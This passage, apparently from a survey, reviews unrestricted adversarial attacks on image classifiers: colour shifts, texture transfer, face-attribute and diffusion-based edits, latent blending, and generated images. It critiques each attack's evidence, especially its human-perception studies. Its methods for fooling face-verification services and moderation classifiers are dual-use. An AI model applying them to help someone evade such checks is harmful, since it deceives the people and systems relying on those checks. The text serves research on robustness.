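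$$x'_H = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x'_S = \operatorname{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad x'_V = x_V.$$

The attacker searches by trial and error for the smallest saturation shift that changes the classifier's label. In each trial, they draw a random hue shift from the whole colour wheel. The saturation shift comes from a range that starts at zero and widens with every trial, because very grey or very garish pictures look less natural. The search needs no gradients and stops as soon as the label changes.

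The table tracks one pixel of a brown boot through an invented search. The search has at most ten trials, so the saturation range grows by 0.1 with each trial.

| Trial | Hue shift | Saturation shift | New hue, saturation, value | Red, green, blue | Colour | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.06, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.28, 0.15 | Brown | Boot |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.18, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.15 | Olive | Boot |
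| 2 | 0.97 | +0.06 | 0.03, 0.76, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.19, 0.12 | Reddish brown | Boot |
| 3 | 0.32 | −0.14 | 0.38, 0.56, 0.50 | 0.22, 0.50, 0.30 | Green | Boot |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.56, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.41, 0.50 | Dull blue | Sandal |

In the second trial, the hue passes 1 and wraps around to 0.03. By the fourth, the blue value has changed by 0.35, about eleven times the usual budget of 8/255, but the outline of the boot is intact.

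With up to 1,000 trials per image, the attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6% to 5.7% on CIFAR-10. More than 14% of the images needed only one trial. The robust classifier of Mądry and colleagues did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%, because its training covered only small pixel changes. But the attack varies only two numbers, which gives an attacker little control over which wrong label the classifier outputs. Targeted attacks succeeded 35.4% of the time with CIFAR-10's ten classes, and Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, measured a success rate of 1.2% on ImageNet.

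Even the untargeted search succeeded on just 14.2% of images when Fazlija and colleagues ran it against a robust ImageNet classifier. They had kept only images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, which makes any attack harder.

Because of the shape bias, people still recognise recoloured aeroplanes and trucks, but a lemon shifted toward green may pass for a lime, and then the classifier's new label could be right. A uniform shift also recolours the whole image, so it may turn a boot a believable blue but the grass under it an unnatural purple.

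### Recolouring some regions and not others

Later attacks tried to avoid unnatural colours on things that have only a few believable ones. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) used a fixed rule that treated people, sky, water and plants as sensitive, kept their colours within natural-looking ranges and recoloured the rest freely.

Bhattad and colleagues left the decision to a colourisation network, which turns black-and-white photographs into colour ones. The network receives the lightness $X_L$ of every pixel and some hints: a few spots of colour $X_{ab}$ and a mask $M$ that marks their positions. In the attack, named cAdv, the lightness and the network stay fixed. The attacker follows the gradient back through the classifier $F$ and the colourisation network $C$, and adjusts only the hints and the mask:

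$$\min_{M,\,X_{ab}} J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M)),\, t\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss for the target class $t$. The colourisation network learned from real photographs, so its colours vary smoothly and stop at the edges of objects.

It also gives a probability for each possible colour of each pixel. For a road, nearly all the probability falls on grey, while for an umbrella it spreads over many colours. Bhattad and colleagues group the image into eight areas by colour and place 50 hints with the true colours in the four least ambiguous areas. These hints keep the road grey but let the attack change the umbrella's colour. Three standard ImageNet classifiers assigned more than 99% of the images to the target class.

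Too few hints allow unnatural colours, and too many (500 in one test) often do as well, because it is hard for the optimiser to match them all while also fooling the classifier. The attack also produced unnatural colours when Bhattad and colleagues altered the colourisation network itself instead of the hints. In one image, a grey road turned blue and the classifier's label was "tench", a kind of fish, although a car was still plainly visible. Pictures pushed toward "golf cart" turned green. The classifier evidently uses the colours that usually surround an object as evidence for it, so this attack exploits something a person can see and name.

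Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, took their colours from real scenes. Their attack, NCF, works as follows:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions such as "car" and "mountain".
2. For each region, the attacker draws one of 20 colour distributions typical of that kind of object, from a library built on labelled photographs. The library covers 150 kinds.
3. The attacker blends the chosen distributions, weighted by area, into one target distribution with mean colour $\mu_H$.
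4. A 3-by-3 matrix $T$ recolours the image so that the spread of its colours matches the target: $x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H$, where $\mu_x$ is the original mean colour.
5. The attacker tries 50 random combinations on a substitute classifier and keeps the one that most raises the best wrong logit relative to the correct one.
6. Gradient steps then adjust each entry of $T$ by up to 0.2. The attacker repeats the search ten times and keeps the best result.

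The fourth step is a weak point because a single matrix recolours every pixel. The library has believable colours for cars and for mountains, but nothing ensures that the car ends up with a car's colours. This may explain why Fazlija and colleagues' NCF images often had strong colour over the whole picture, including an unrealistic red in a photograph of a lizard.

### Borrowing a texture

Bhattad and colleagues also built a texture attack, tAdv. When an image passes through a network, some of the network's filters respond together, and which ones do so depends on the texture. A Gram matrix records these joint responses without recording where in the picture they occur. The attacker changes the pixels of the original image $I_v$ so that its Gram matrices approach those of a texture source $I_t$, while the classifier moves toward the target class:

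$$\min_{I_v} \; \alpha L_{\text{texture}}(I_v, I_t) + \beta J(F(I_v), t).$$

With $\alpha$ at 250 and $\beta$ at 0.001, most of the change comes from the texture term. A random source image leaves obvious artefacts, so the attacker picks the image of the target class whose features are closest to the original's. For example, a lighthouse labelled "beacon" takes its texture from a similar-looking picture of a nautilus shell.

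The image keeps its content because the source is similar and the optimiser stops after 14 small steps, or after three such rounds in a stronger version. No term in the objective preserves the content, so if the process runs too long, the photograph turns into something like a painting.

### Glasses, hair and other attributes

Any photograph has colour and texture, but faces also have attributes such as glasses and age, many of which generative networks can edit separately. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) uses Fader Networks, which encode a face and then decode it with adjustable settings $a$ for these attributes. The attacker keeps the encoding fixed and optimises only $a$ until the classifier gives the edited face $x' = G(x, a)$ a different label. The face stays recognisable as long as the decoder has learned to change one attribute without altering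 the rest of the face.

The attacked model classified faces as male or female and was 99.7% accurate on ordinary photographs. The table shows its accuracy on 500 edited photographs. In the comparison column, the attacker tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst.

| Attributes the attacker may change | Editing network | Accuracy after optimisation | Accuracy after ten random tries |
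|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Fader | 52% | 89% |
| Age | Fader | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | Fader | 14% | 90% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | Fader | 1% | 81% |
| Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | AttGAN | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| The same five and eyebrows | AttGAN | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Within each editing network, changing more attributes generally made the attack stronger. But with five attributes in AttGAN, a similar editing network, random guessing beat the optimiser by a wide margin, so the 70.4% result reflects a poor search more than a robust classifier.

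Attributes are also hard to separate. Some edits badly damaged the faces, and the classifier labelled a number of those correctly. A moustache or a different nose can also change whether viewers take a face for a man's or a woman's, so the original label may no longer fit. Joshi and colleagues ran no test with people, and viewers may have agreed with some of the classifier's answers that were counted as errors.

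Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, set a harder goal. Their attacker edits a face so that a verification system accepts it as a particular other person. An editing network first makes a second version of the photograph with one attribute changed, such as blonde hair instead of black. The attacker then mixes the two versions inside the network, between its encoder and its decoder:

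$$x' = G_{\text{dec}}\big(\beta \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c) + (1-\beta) \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c_{\text{new}})\big).$$

Here $c$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ are the old and new attributes, and $\beta$ holds a mixing weight between 0 and 1 for each entry of the network's internal description of the image. The first term of the objective penalises the distance between the system's code for $x'$ and its code for the target person. The second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring weights, which would show up as blotches.

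Qiu and colleagues also tried a simpler version with a single weight, which works like a slider from black hair to blonde. It succeeded 0.08% of the time, against 100% for the full set of weights at the same threshold. The hair-colour edit determines where the picture may change and roughly how, but the system errs because of thousands of small adjustments within those limits, not because of the change of hair colour that a viewer sees. SemanticAdv is therefore closer to pixel noise than its name suggests.

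Qiu and colleagues compared images optimised in one go with images from a two-step attack, which edits the picture first and then adds faint noise. They tested both on two commercial face-verification services that they had not used to compute the images. At a threshold where about one stranger in a thousand would pass, the two-step images succeeded 47.45% of the time on one service and 20% on the other, while the images optimised in one go reached 67.69% and 36.5%. This is some evidence that optimising in one go transfers better, but the two-step attack used a noise method that transfers poorly. A stronger noise attack with no edit reached 56.12% and 30%.

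The method also works on street scenes, where it edits the layout. In one example, Qiu and colleagues inserted a car beside a pedestrian, and the model that labels each region of the scene no longer marked the pedestrian.

### Editing inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model can redraw almost anything, not only the attributes that an attribute editor has learned. It usually denoises in a latent space, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. To attack an existing photograph, the attacker first runs the denoising steps backwards to turn the photograph into a partly noisy code. Running the steps forwards from that code would reproduce nearly the same photograph, so the attacker alters the code first.

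Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, presented this as DiffAttack, using the public model Stable Diffusion. They optimise the code $x_t$ for a sum of three terms:

$$\min_{x_t} \; \alpha L_{\text{attack}} + \beta L_{\text{transfer}} + \gamma L_{\text{structure}}.$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ falls as a substitute classifier's confidence in the true class drops. $L_{\text{transfer}}$ concerns the diffusion model's cross-attention, which links each word of a caption to the parts of the picture it describes. The attacker spreads the attention for "boot" evenly over the image, so the diffusion model no longer locates the boot. Chen and colleagues reason that an image that also fools this broadly trained model should transfer better to unknown classifiers. $L_{\text{structure}}$ keeps the self-attention, which reflects how parts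 of the picture relate to one another, close to that of the unaltered photograph.

The attacker also has to decide how far back to run the denoising steps. Early steps set the layout, and late ones set the fine detail. Going further back lets the attack change more but can destroy the original content, while stopping too soon leaves too little to change. DiffAttack's standard settings use 20 steps and begin the attack at step 15. Fazlija and colleagues found that DiffAttack mostly alters edges in the background and often leaves unnaturally smooth surfaces or garbled writing.

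ACA, another diffusion attack from 2023, works through the complete denoising process. Computing an exact gradient would require backpropagating through every step, so ACA approximates it. The attacker adjusts the latent code ten times within a fixed budget, and a penalty on squared differences restrains the result. In tests by Fazlija and colleagues, this penalty did not preserve the content. ACA produced what were effectively new pictures, with an abstract main object and little background detail. This fits the trade-off that Chen and colleagues describe, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

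Newer work focuses on the conflict between resembling the original image and fooling the classifier. *SCA* (2024) adds semantic guidance throughout generation to keep the result closer to the original. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats resemblance and attack success as conflicting goals that the attacker must satisfy together.

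### What people noticed

The evidence from human observers is weaker than the claims about what people perceive. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on their own judgement that the objects in their images stayed recognisable. Yuan and colleagues called NCF's changes imperceptible to humans based on automated quality scores of 4.94 for altered images and 5.03 for originals. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the papers that introduced ColorFool, DiffAttack and ACA also used only automated measures.

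Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 online workers pairs of images for three seconds, one original and one altered, and asked which was realistic. If workers could not tell the images apart, they would choose the altered one half the time. They chose it 47.6% of the time for cAdv and 43.3% for tAdv. Bhattad and colleagues call these figures averages, but in their results the figures belong to the most convincing setting of each attack. Rates in other settings were as low as 42.7% for cAdv and 40.6% for tAdv, while the rate for one pixel-noise attack was 49.7%.

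Qiu and colleagues collected 2,620 judgements from 77 people. Participants picked SemanticAdv's faces as reasonable-looking in 39.14% of trials and faces with pixel noise in 30.27%. Qiu and colleagues call 39.14% close to a random guess of 50%, but the margin of error is only about two points, so participants clearly noticed a difference.

These attacks fared worse in the later study by Fazlija and colleagues. Participants rated single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the attacks targeted a robust classifier. The table also includes AdvPP, a diffusion attack that samples images likely to fool the classifier while keeping the original's meaning.

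| Attack | Success against the classifier | Average rating, altered images | Average rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

The smallest gap between altered and real images is 1.1 points, more than five times the permitted 0.2. NCF was the best at fooling the classifier and had the lowest ratings, while AdvPP was the worst at fooling it and had the highest. People who saw AdvPP or ACA images trusted the real photographs less and spent longer on each picture.

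cAdv nearly passed in one study and failed badly in the other. The difference probably comes from both sides of the experiment. A robust classifier forces the attacker to make larger changes. The raters in the later study also had as long as they liked, and had just seen examples of recoloured pictures. A shopper who glances at a listing is more like the workers with three seconds, and a moderator who looks for edits is more like the later raters.

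Automated assessments were unreliable substitutes for human judgement. NCF ranked first on a combined score from eight standard image-quality measures, although people found it the least convincing. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, did better as a detector. It rated 95.8% of real photographs as real and 94.7% of NCF images as modified, but it flagged only 61.4% of ACA images and 29.5% of AdvPP images.

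All three studies measured how genuine the pictures looked, which is relevant only to whether people notice the manipulation. None asked people to name the object or the person, so it is only an assumption that viewers still see a lizard or the same face. This assumption is safe for a mild change of hue but doubtful for ACA's abstract redrawings. If viewers can no longer identify the object in a redrawing, the image does not meet the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example.

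## Moving an image toward another class in a learned representation

An attacker who recolours a boot wants people to still see a boot. An attacker can also move the boot image toward a second image, such as one of a sandal. The difference between the two images determines what changes, and a limit on how far the boot image moves determines how much. A tight limit gives a boot with a few odd details, and a very loose one gives a sandal.

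Schneider and Apruzzese described and tested an attack of this kind in a 2022 paper at a workshop of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They then published a journal article on fooling humans and classifiers, *Dual Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

### Two encoders and two decoders

Schneider and Apruzzese want the adversarial example $X_A$ to resemble both the target image $X_T$ and the original image $X_O$. These aims conflict, so the attack gets as close to the target as it can while staying within a pixel distance $\eta$ of the original. They also require the classifier to assign $X_A$ to the target's class, but the search stops at the distance limit without checking the label.

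The simplest way to move toward the target is to blend the pixels:

$$X_A = b\,X_O + (1-b)\,X_T, \qquad \text{with the smallest } b \in [0,1] \text{ such that } \|X_O - X_A\| < \eta.$$

The weight $b$ is the original's share of the blend. The result is the boot at $b=1$, the sandal at $b=0$, and the two images overlaid in between. Schneider and Apruzzese therefore prefer to blend the images' codes and decode the result.

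They use two kinds of code. The first comes from the attacked classifier itself. They cut the network at a late layer $t$ and treat the part up to the cut, $M_{-t}$, as an encoder. An image's code is then the list of that layer's outputs, called activations. They train a decoder $R$ to rebuild images from these activations by minimising

$$\|X - R(M_{-t}(X))\|$$

over ordinary training images. The technique comes from research on explaining classifiers, where the rebuilt picture shows a person what the network has retained.

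The classifier retains only part of the image. A T-shirt's print doesn't affect its class, so the late layers tend to discard the print, and $R$ replaces it with something average, such as a plain grey front with a blurred outline. The second kind of code comes from a separate autoencoder with encoder $E$ and decoder $R'$. Its training penalises every wrong pixel, so this code tends to preserve the print too.

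The proposed attack combines them:

1. Pass the boot through $M_{-t}$ and $R$. The result, $X'_O$, is a boot without the details that the classifier ignores.
2. Encode $X'_O$ and the sandal $X_T$ with the autoencoder.
3. Blend the two codes: $b\,E(X'_O) + (1-b)\,E(X_T)$.
4. Decode the blend with $R'$ to get $X_A$.
5. Measure the pixel distance between $X_A$ and the original boot, adjust $b$ and repeat from step 3.

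The sandal keeps all its details, because the attacker wants the result to resemble that particular sandal.

The first step deliberately removes unusual details from the image. An autoencoder reconstructs common-looking images well and unusual ones badly, and its errors count against the limit even though they bring the boot no closer to the sandal. Suppose the limit is 15 and a rare buckle causes a reconstruction error of 9, at right angles to the direction of the target. By Pythagoras, the attacker can then move only 12 toward the sandal. Removing the buckle first makes the boot more average, which reduces the error. Schneider and Apruzzese also reason that the removal does not make the attack less likely to fool the classifier, which did not use the buckle anyway.

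But removing the buckle also uses up some of the distance that $\eta$ allows, because $\eta$ limits the distance from the original boot with its buckle. It is unclear whether the removal saves more distance than it uses. The experiments do not include the natural comparison, which would blend plain autoencoder codes, from $E(X_O)$ to $E(X_T)$, without removing anything from either image.

The method also gives the attacker less control than the word "concept" suggests. It moves every feature in which the two codes differ, so the attacker can't choose to lower a shoe's heel and change nothing else. A person can only name the changes afterwards.

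### A search with its branches swapped

Schneider and Apruzzese find $b$ by binary search. They start with the range from 0 to 1, decode the blend at the midpoint and measure its distance from the original. They then keep one half of the range and repeat until the range is no wider than 0.01, which takes seven trials.

If the distance at the midpoint is within the limit $\eta$, the attacker can move closer to the target, so the search should continue among smaller values of $b$, and otherwise among larger ones. The printed algorithm does the reverse, raising the lower end of the range when the distance is below $\eta$ and reducing the upper end otherwise.

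The table runs both versions on a pixel blend of two digits that are 37.15 apart, with a limit of 25.

| Trial | $b$, corrected search | Distance from original | $b$, printed search | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 18.58 | 0.500 | 18.58 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 27.86 | 0.750 | 9.29 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 23.22 | 0.875 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 25.54 | 0.938 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 0.344 | 24.38 | 0.969 | 1.16 |
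| 6 | 0.328 | 24.96 | 0.984 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.320 | 25.25 | 0.992 | 0.29 |

The corrected search converges on the limit, while the printed one moves back to the original and returns it almost unchanged. If the two digits were more than 50 apart, the printed search's first midpoint would be over the limit, and the search would then wrongly continue all the way to the target.

The mistake is almost certainly in the write-up, not the experiments. The reported average distances from the original are 24.71 to 24.85 with a limit of 25, and 14.84 to 14.95 with a limit of 15. The search as printed could not have produced averages so close to the limit for every variant.

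Even the corrected search returns the last image it decoded, which in the table is slightly over the limit. A careful implementation would return the last image within the limit instead.

Using a decoder creates a bigger difficulty, because binary search assumes that the distance from the original shrinks steadily as $b$ grows. This is true of pixel blends, but a decoded image can move away from the original and back again. Schneider and Apruzzese acknowledge that their search may find only a local optimum and suggest searching several intervals.

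Sometimes there is no solution because the autoencoder rebuilds even the unmoved original with an error above $\eta$. This happened with garments that had seemingly random dots. Schneider and Apruzzese therefore passed every image through another autoencoder before the attack, which made such garments look more ordinary. The limit then applies to the smoothed image. A picture of a dotted dress for sale would lose some of its dots before the attack began, but a buyer would compare the final image with the real dress.

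### Four variants on digits and clothes

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothes, shoes and bags. Both contain 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, which Schneider and Apruzzese enlarged to 32 by 32. They attacked VGG-11, a standard network, and cut it at the last layer that detects local patterns. To test whether the attacks also worked on other networks, they used VGG-13, a slightly deeper network of the same family, and ResNet-10, which has a different design. Average accuracy on unaltered images was above 99% for MNIST and above 90% for Fashion-MNIST.

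For each class, Schneider and Apruzzese used every test image from the other nine classes once as an original, and paired it with a random target image from the chosen class. This produced about 9,000 adversarial examples per class in each run. They had standardised the pixel values, so the limits of 25 for digits and 15 for clothes allow typical changes of about 0.78 and 0.47 standard deviations, respectively, in each of the 1,024 pixels.

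In the table, "reduced" means an image first went through $M_{-t}$ and $R$ and lost the details that the classifier ignores. The last three columns give the share of adversarial examples that still received the original's label, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Images | What the attacker blends | Distance from original | Distance from target | VGG-11 (attacked) | VGG-13 | ResNet-10 |
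|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 24.73 | 12.42 | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| Digits | Classifier codes | 24.71 | 24.38 | 44% | 41% | 42% |
| Digits | Autoencoder codes, target reduced | 24.85 | 19.87 | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Digits | Autoencoder codes, original reduced (proposed) | 24.73 | 20.41 | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Clothes | Pixels | 14.95 | 20.83 | 42% | 44% | 41% |
| Clothes | Classifier codes | 14.84 | 27.23 | 64% | 62% | 62% |
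| Clothes | Autoencoder codes, target reduced | 14.85 | 25.84 | 57% | 58% | 56% |
| Clothes | Autoencoder codes, original reduced (proposed) | 14.92 | 25.22 | 53% | 53% | 51% |

Plain pixel blending fooled every network more often than any other method, on both digits and clothes. The proposed method came second. It stopped VGG-11 from assigning the original label to 79% of digits and 47% of clothes.

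Those two figures are upper limits on how often the attacker got the target's label. Some of the images may have ended up in a third class, and the table does not separate them. VGG-11 would also have mislabelled up to a tenth of the clothes without any attack. Blur from the decoders may explain some of the other errors, but the table has no row for images that were encoded and decoded without being moved toward a target.

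Blending classifier codes worked worst. Schneider and Apruzzese explain that $R$ rebuilds images poorly, so the resulting image reaches the distance limit before it has moved far toward the target.

The four variants rank in the same order on both datasets by accuracy but not by distance from the target, although the paper also claims the same order for distance. On clothes, reducing the original gets closer to the target than reducing the target does (25.22 against 25.84), but on digits it ends up farther away (20.41 against 19.87). The paper's explanation for the difference between these two variants, that a reduced target leads the search toward the wrong picture, therefore fits the distances only on clothes.

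### Two-thirds of the way to the target

The pixel blend's strong results look less impressive once one works out what the images contain. A blend lies on the straight line between the original and the target, so its two distances are shares of the distance between them:

$$\|X_A - X_O\| = (1-b)\,\|X_T - X_O\|, \qquad \|X_A - X_T\| = b\,\|X_T - X_O\|.$$

The two distances add up to the whole distance between the original and the target. For digits, the total is 24.73 + 12.42 = 37.15, so the target's share is 24.73 / 37.15, or 67%. (This divides one average by another, so the average of the individual shares may differ a little.) If the original is a 2 and the target a 5, the typical "adversarial example" is a 5 at two-thirds strength with a 2 at one-third strength behind it. VGG-11 therefore rarely classifies it as a 2, and many people would probably read it as a 5 too. When two digits are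 less than 25 apart, the search returns the target itself or something very close to it.

The same calculation for clothes gives a distance of 35.78 and a target share of 42%. The original still has the larger share, yet VGG-11 stopped predicting the original class 58% of the time. This is better evidence of real mistakes than the result on digits. But Fashion-MNIST has separate classes for shirts, pullovers and coats, which look much alike at this size, so a modest change can legitimately turn one into another.

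The limits of 25 and 15 thus differ greatly in practice, though Schneider and Apruzzese say an attacker can choose them freely. One lets the attacker cross most of the gap between two classes, and the other less than half. This choice may explain much of the difference in success between digits and clothes.

The other variants leave the straight line between the original and the target, so their distances to those two points add up to more than the length of the line. On digits, the proposed method moved 24.73 away from the original but only 16.74 closer to the target, about 68% of what a straight line would have achieved. With classifier codes, the figure was 52%. On clothes, it was 71% for the proposed method and 58% for classifier codes.

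Some of this detour is intended. Images on the straight line between a boot and a sandal in pixel space show one shoe overlaid on the other, so a believable shoe halfway between the two must lie off that line. But blur also moves an image off the line, and pixel distances do not distinguish a well-drawn new shoe from a blurry one.

### Why all three networks made similar numbers of errors

For each variant, the error rates of the three networks differ by at most three percentage points. Schneider and Apruzzese take this as evidence that their adversarial examples transfer well. The similarity needs explaining, because noise computed on one network is usually less effective on another.

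No network takes part in making the pixel blend, so there is nothing to transfer. All three networks respond to the 5 because the picture they receive is partly a 5.

The proposed method uses VGG-11 only to remove details, not to find changes that would mislead it. If the attack exploited some peculiarity of VGG-11, that network should make the most errors, but it made no more than VGG-13 and slightly fewer than ResNet-10. This suggests that the images contain real evidence for another class, which any competent classifier would detect. In many cases the image's class may have changed, in which case the original label would be the wrong standard for judging the classifier's answer.

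Alternatively, all three networks may rely on the same features, including some that people ignore, because they learned from the same training images. Each explanation could be true for different images.

If the class really changed, the networks should misclassify the same images, but their average error rates are weak evidence of this overlap. On digits, VGG-11 misclassified 79% of the images and VGG-13 misclassified 80%, so at least 59% must have been misclassified by both. On clothes, each network misclassified 47%, possibly with no images in common.

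### Optimising a change instead of following a line

An attacker who wants to exploit the classifier can let it guide the change. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) splits a decoder into two parts, $D_1$ and $D_2$, and inserts a perturbation $p$ between them:

$$x' = D_2\big(D_1(z_0) + p\big).$$

Here $z_0$ is the original image's code. The attacker looks for a $p$ that keeps the image close to the original but makes the network misclassify it. If $D_1$ is the identity, $p$ changes the code directly. If $D_2$ is the identity, $p$ changes pixels, and the attack is ordinary noise. Splitting the decoder somewhere in the middle gives changes between the two.

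The attacker needs no target image, and $p$ can point in any direction, so a much smaller change may be enough. This makes the attack stronger against the classifier but probably less useful against a person. Blending in a sandal adds something sandal-like to the picture, whereas an optimised $p$ may exploit any weakness of the network, whether or not a viewer shares it.

Schneider and Apruzzese propose something similar as future work. They would run a conventional attack on the activations $h = M_{-t}(X_O)$ to find a $p$ that makes the upper layers give the wrong answer, then decode $R(h+p)$ into a picture. The weak point is the return journey. The attacked network receives the picture and computes the activations afresh, and

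$$M_{-t}\big(R(h+p)\big)$$

need not equal $h+p$, especially when $R$ rebuilds images poorly. The change that fooled the upper layers may be lost on the way. An attacker can avoid this by optimising $p$ with the finished picture passing through the whole classifier.

Both approaches need a good decoder, which requires many training images. Schneider and Apruzzese name MRI scans as a case where an attacker might not have enough. Not having the attacked network's weights is less of an obstacle, since an attacker can train a substitute on public data.

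### The case for the latent methods rests on appearance

The pixel blend has the better numbers, so the argument for blending codes has to be that the results look better. Schneider and Apruzzese reject pixel blends because a viewer can easily recognise both pictures in them. Neither a buyer nor a moderator would mistake a boot with a faint sandal over it for a product photograph.

The evidence on the other side is a figure with examples from each variant, which Schneider and Apruzzese assessed themselves. The results vary a lot:

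- Some differ only slightly from the original, such as the dimmed boot that VGG-11 took for a sandal.
- Some are ambiguous. One garment has the top of a dress and, lower down, a dark gap like the one between trouser legs. Several 9s have such a faint loop that a reader could easily take them for 1s.
- Others look like members of the target class with weak traces of the original. Schneider and Apruzzese call these "forged samples".
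- Where the two images had little in common, as with a shoe and a T-shirt or a 2 and a 5, the result could be unrecognisable.

Blending classifier codes also produced a shoe with a higher heel than either the original or the target. The intermediate activations evidently corresponded to a third kind of shoe, so points between two codes can represent content that neither picture contains.

Schneider and Apruzzese thought the autoencoder variant with the reduced target looked "somewhat better", but the variant they propose, with the reduced original, fooled the classifiers more often. A seller who wants to deceive both buyers and software would have to weigh appearance against success with classifiers, and a few printed examples are a poor basis for that decision. Schneider and Apruzzese also knew how each image was made and which class it was supposed to resemble when they judged its appearance.

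The workshop paper reports no test on other people, although other researchers had already shown what to measure. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports two measures from an experiment in which people labelled adversarial examples, including altered MNIST digits. "Human fooled" is the share of images for which people found the attacker's target class the most plausible answer, and "mistake reasonable" is the share for which they found it at least plausible or could not recognise the image as anything. Participants found examples most convincing when they were computed on networks trained with a penalty on steep responses to small changes in the input.

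Applied to Schneider and Apruzzese's images, the first measure would count only the forgeries. The second would also count the ambiguous garments and the unrecognisable blurs, which may make the classifier's error understandable but would not deceive a buyer.

*Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning* (2020) describes another attack through an autoencoder, but its looser standard for fooling people makes success easy to claim. The paper lists the labels that people gave its digits next to the classifier's. It concludes that the images can fool human evaluators because the decoder keeps them realistic and most look like some digit. But a person who reads a realistic 4 as a 4 has not misjudged its category. At most, the person has failed to notice that the image was manipulated.

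To find out whether an attack changed an image's class, researchers need people to label the image before and after the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used this design for pixel-bounded attacks on CIFAR-10. Three people each labelled 2,629 images that had fooled the study's best classifier, along with the unaltered versions, and marked how hard each image was to identify. The unaltered versions are needed because some small images are hard to recognise even without an attack, so mistakes on those can't be attributed to it. All three labellers belonged to the research group, which is a weakness, but wishful thinking is less likely to affect naming an object than judging whether one's own images look realistic.

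Tests on people are rare in this field. *Position* (2025) screened 9,275 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors. Two dealt with perception and none with the effect on people's decisions. The true number is probably higher, because the screening compared abstracts with descriptions of six topics and would have missed papers that mention a human test only in the main text.

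A small study could test Schneider and Apruzzese's claim. Participants could see pixel blends and decoded blends of the same pairs at the same limit, name each object or answer "cannot tell", and then say whether the picture looked manipulated. Labels for the unaltered pictures would provide the baseline. The decoded blends would have to arouse clearly less suspicion than the pixel blends to make up for fooling the classifiers less often.

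## Generating new images of the same concept

An attacker who needs a picture of a boot, but not of any particular boot, does not need an original image. A generative network can produce as many boots as the attacker wants, and the attacker only has to steer it to one that the classifier gets wrong. People should still see a boot and have no reason to suspect the picture. The attacker therefore wants people to miss the manipulation, whereas an attacker who turns a boot into a sandal wants them to misjudge the category.

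Earlier attacks preserve a broad concept, such as the class "dog", while a newer attack tries to preserve a narrower one, such as the identity of one particular dog.

### Any member of a class

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a generative network $g$ that takes a random code $z$ and a class $y$ and draws an image of that class. The attacker keeps $y$ fixed and searches for a code that minimises

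$$-\log f(y_{\text{tar}} \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\} \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z,y)).$$

The first term pushes the attacked classifier $f$ toward the target class. The second keeps the code close to a random starting point $z^0$, so that different searches produce different images. The third uses a separate classifier $c$ to check that the image still belongs to its intended class.

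A newly generated image has no original to supply its true label, so Song and colleagues had five online workers label each image, with the option of "N/A", and used the majority vote. One of the digit classifiers they attacked came with a proof that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it on at most 5.8% of the training images. Of the generated digits that fooled it, 88.8% looked like the intended digit to the workers. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only small changes to existing images.

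The workers could name the generated digits, but they could often tell that a machine had drawn them. When they saw a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time for one classifier and 78.2% for another, where guessing would give 50%. They picked out digits altered with pixel noise more often, 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, when the noise was strong enough to fool the same classifiers about as often as the generated digits did.

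Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, used a diffusion model instead. After each denoising step, the attacker nudges the half-finished image $x$ toward the target class:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + s\,\sigma^2\, \nabla_x \log f(y_{\text{tar}} \mid x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level of that step and $s$ sets the strength of the nudge. Dai and colleagues argue that many small nudges damage the picture less than a search through the codes of an older generative network, which is very sensitive to changes in its code. Such a network may respond to a request for a 0 that the classifier reads as a 6 by drawing an actual 6. Dai and colleagues call this a flipped label. The classifier is right about such an image, but an automated count records a successful attack.

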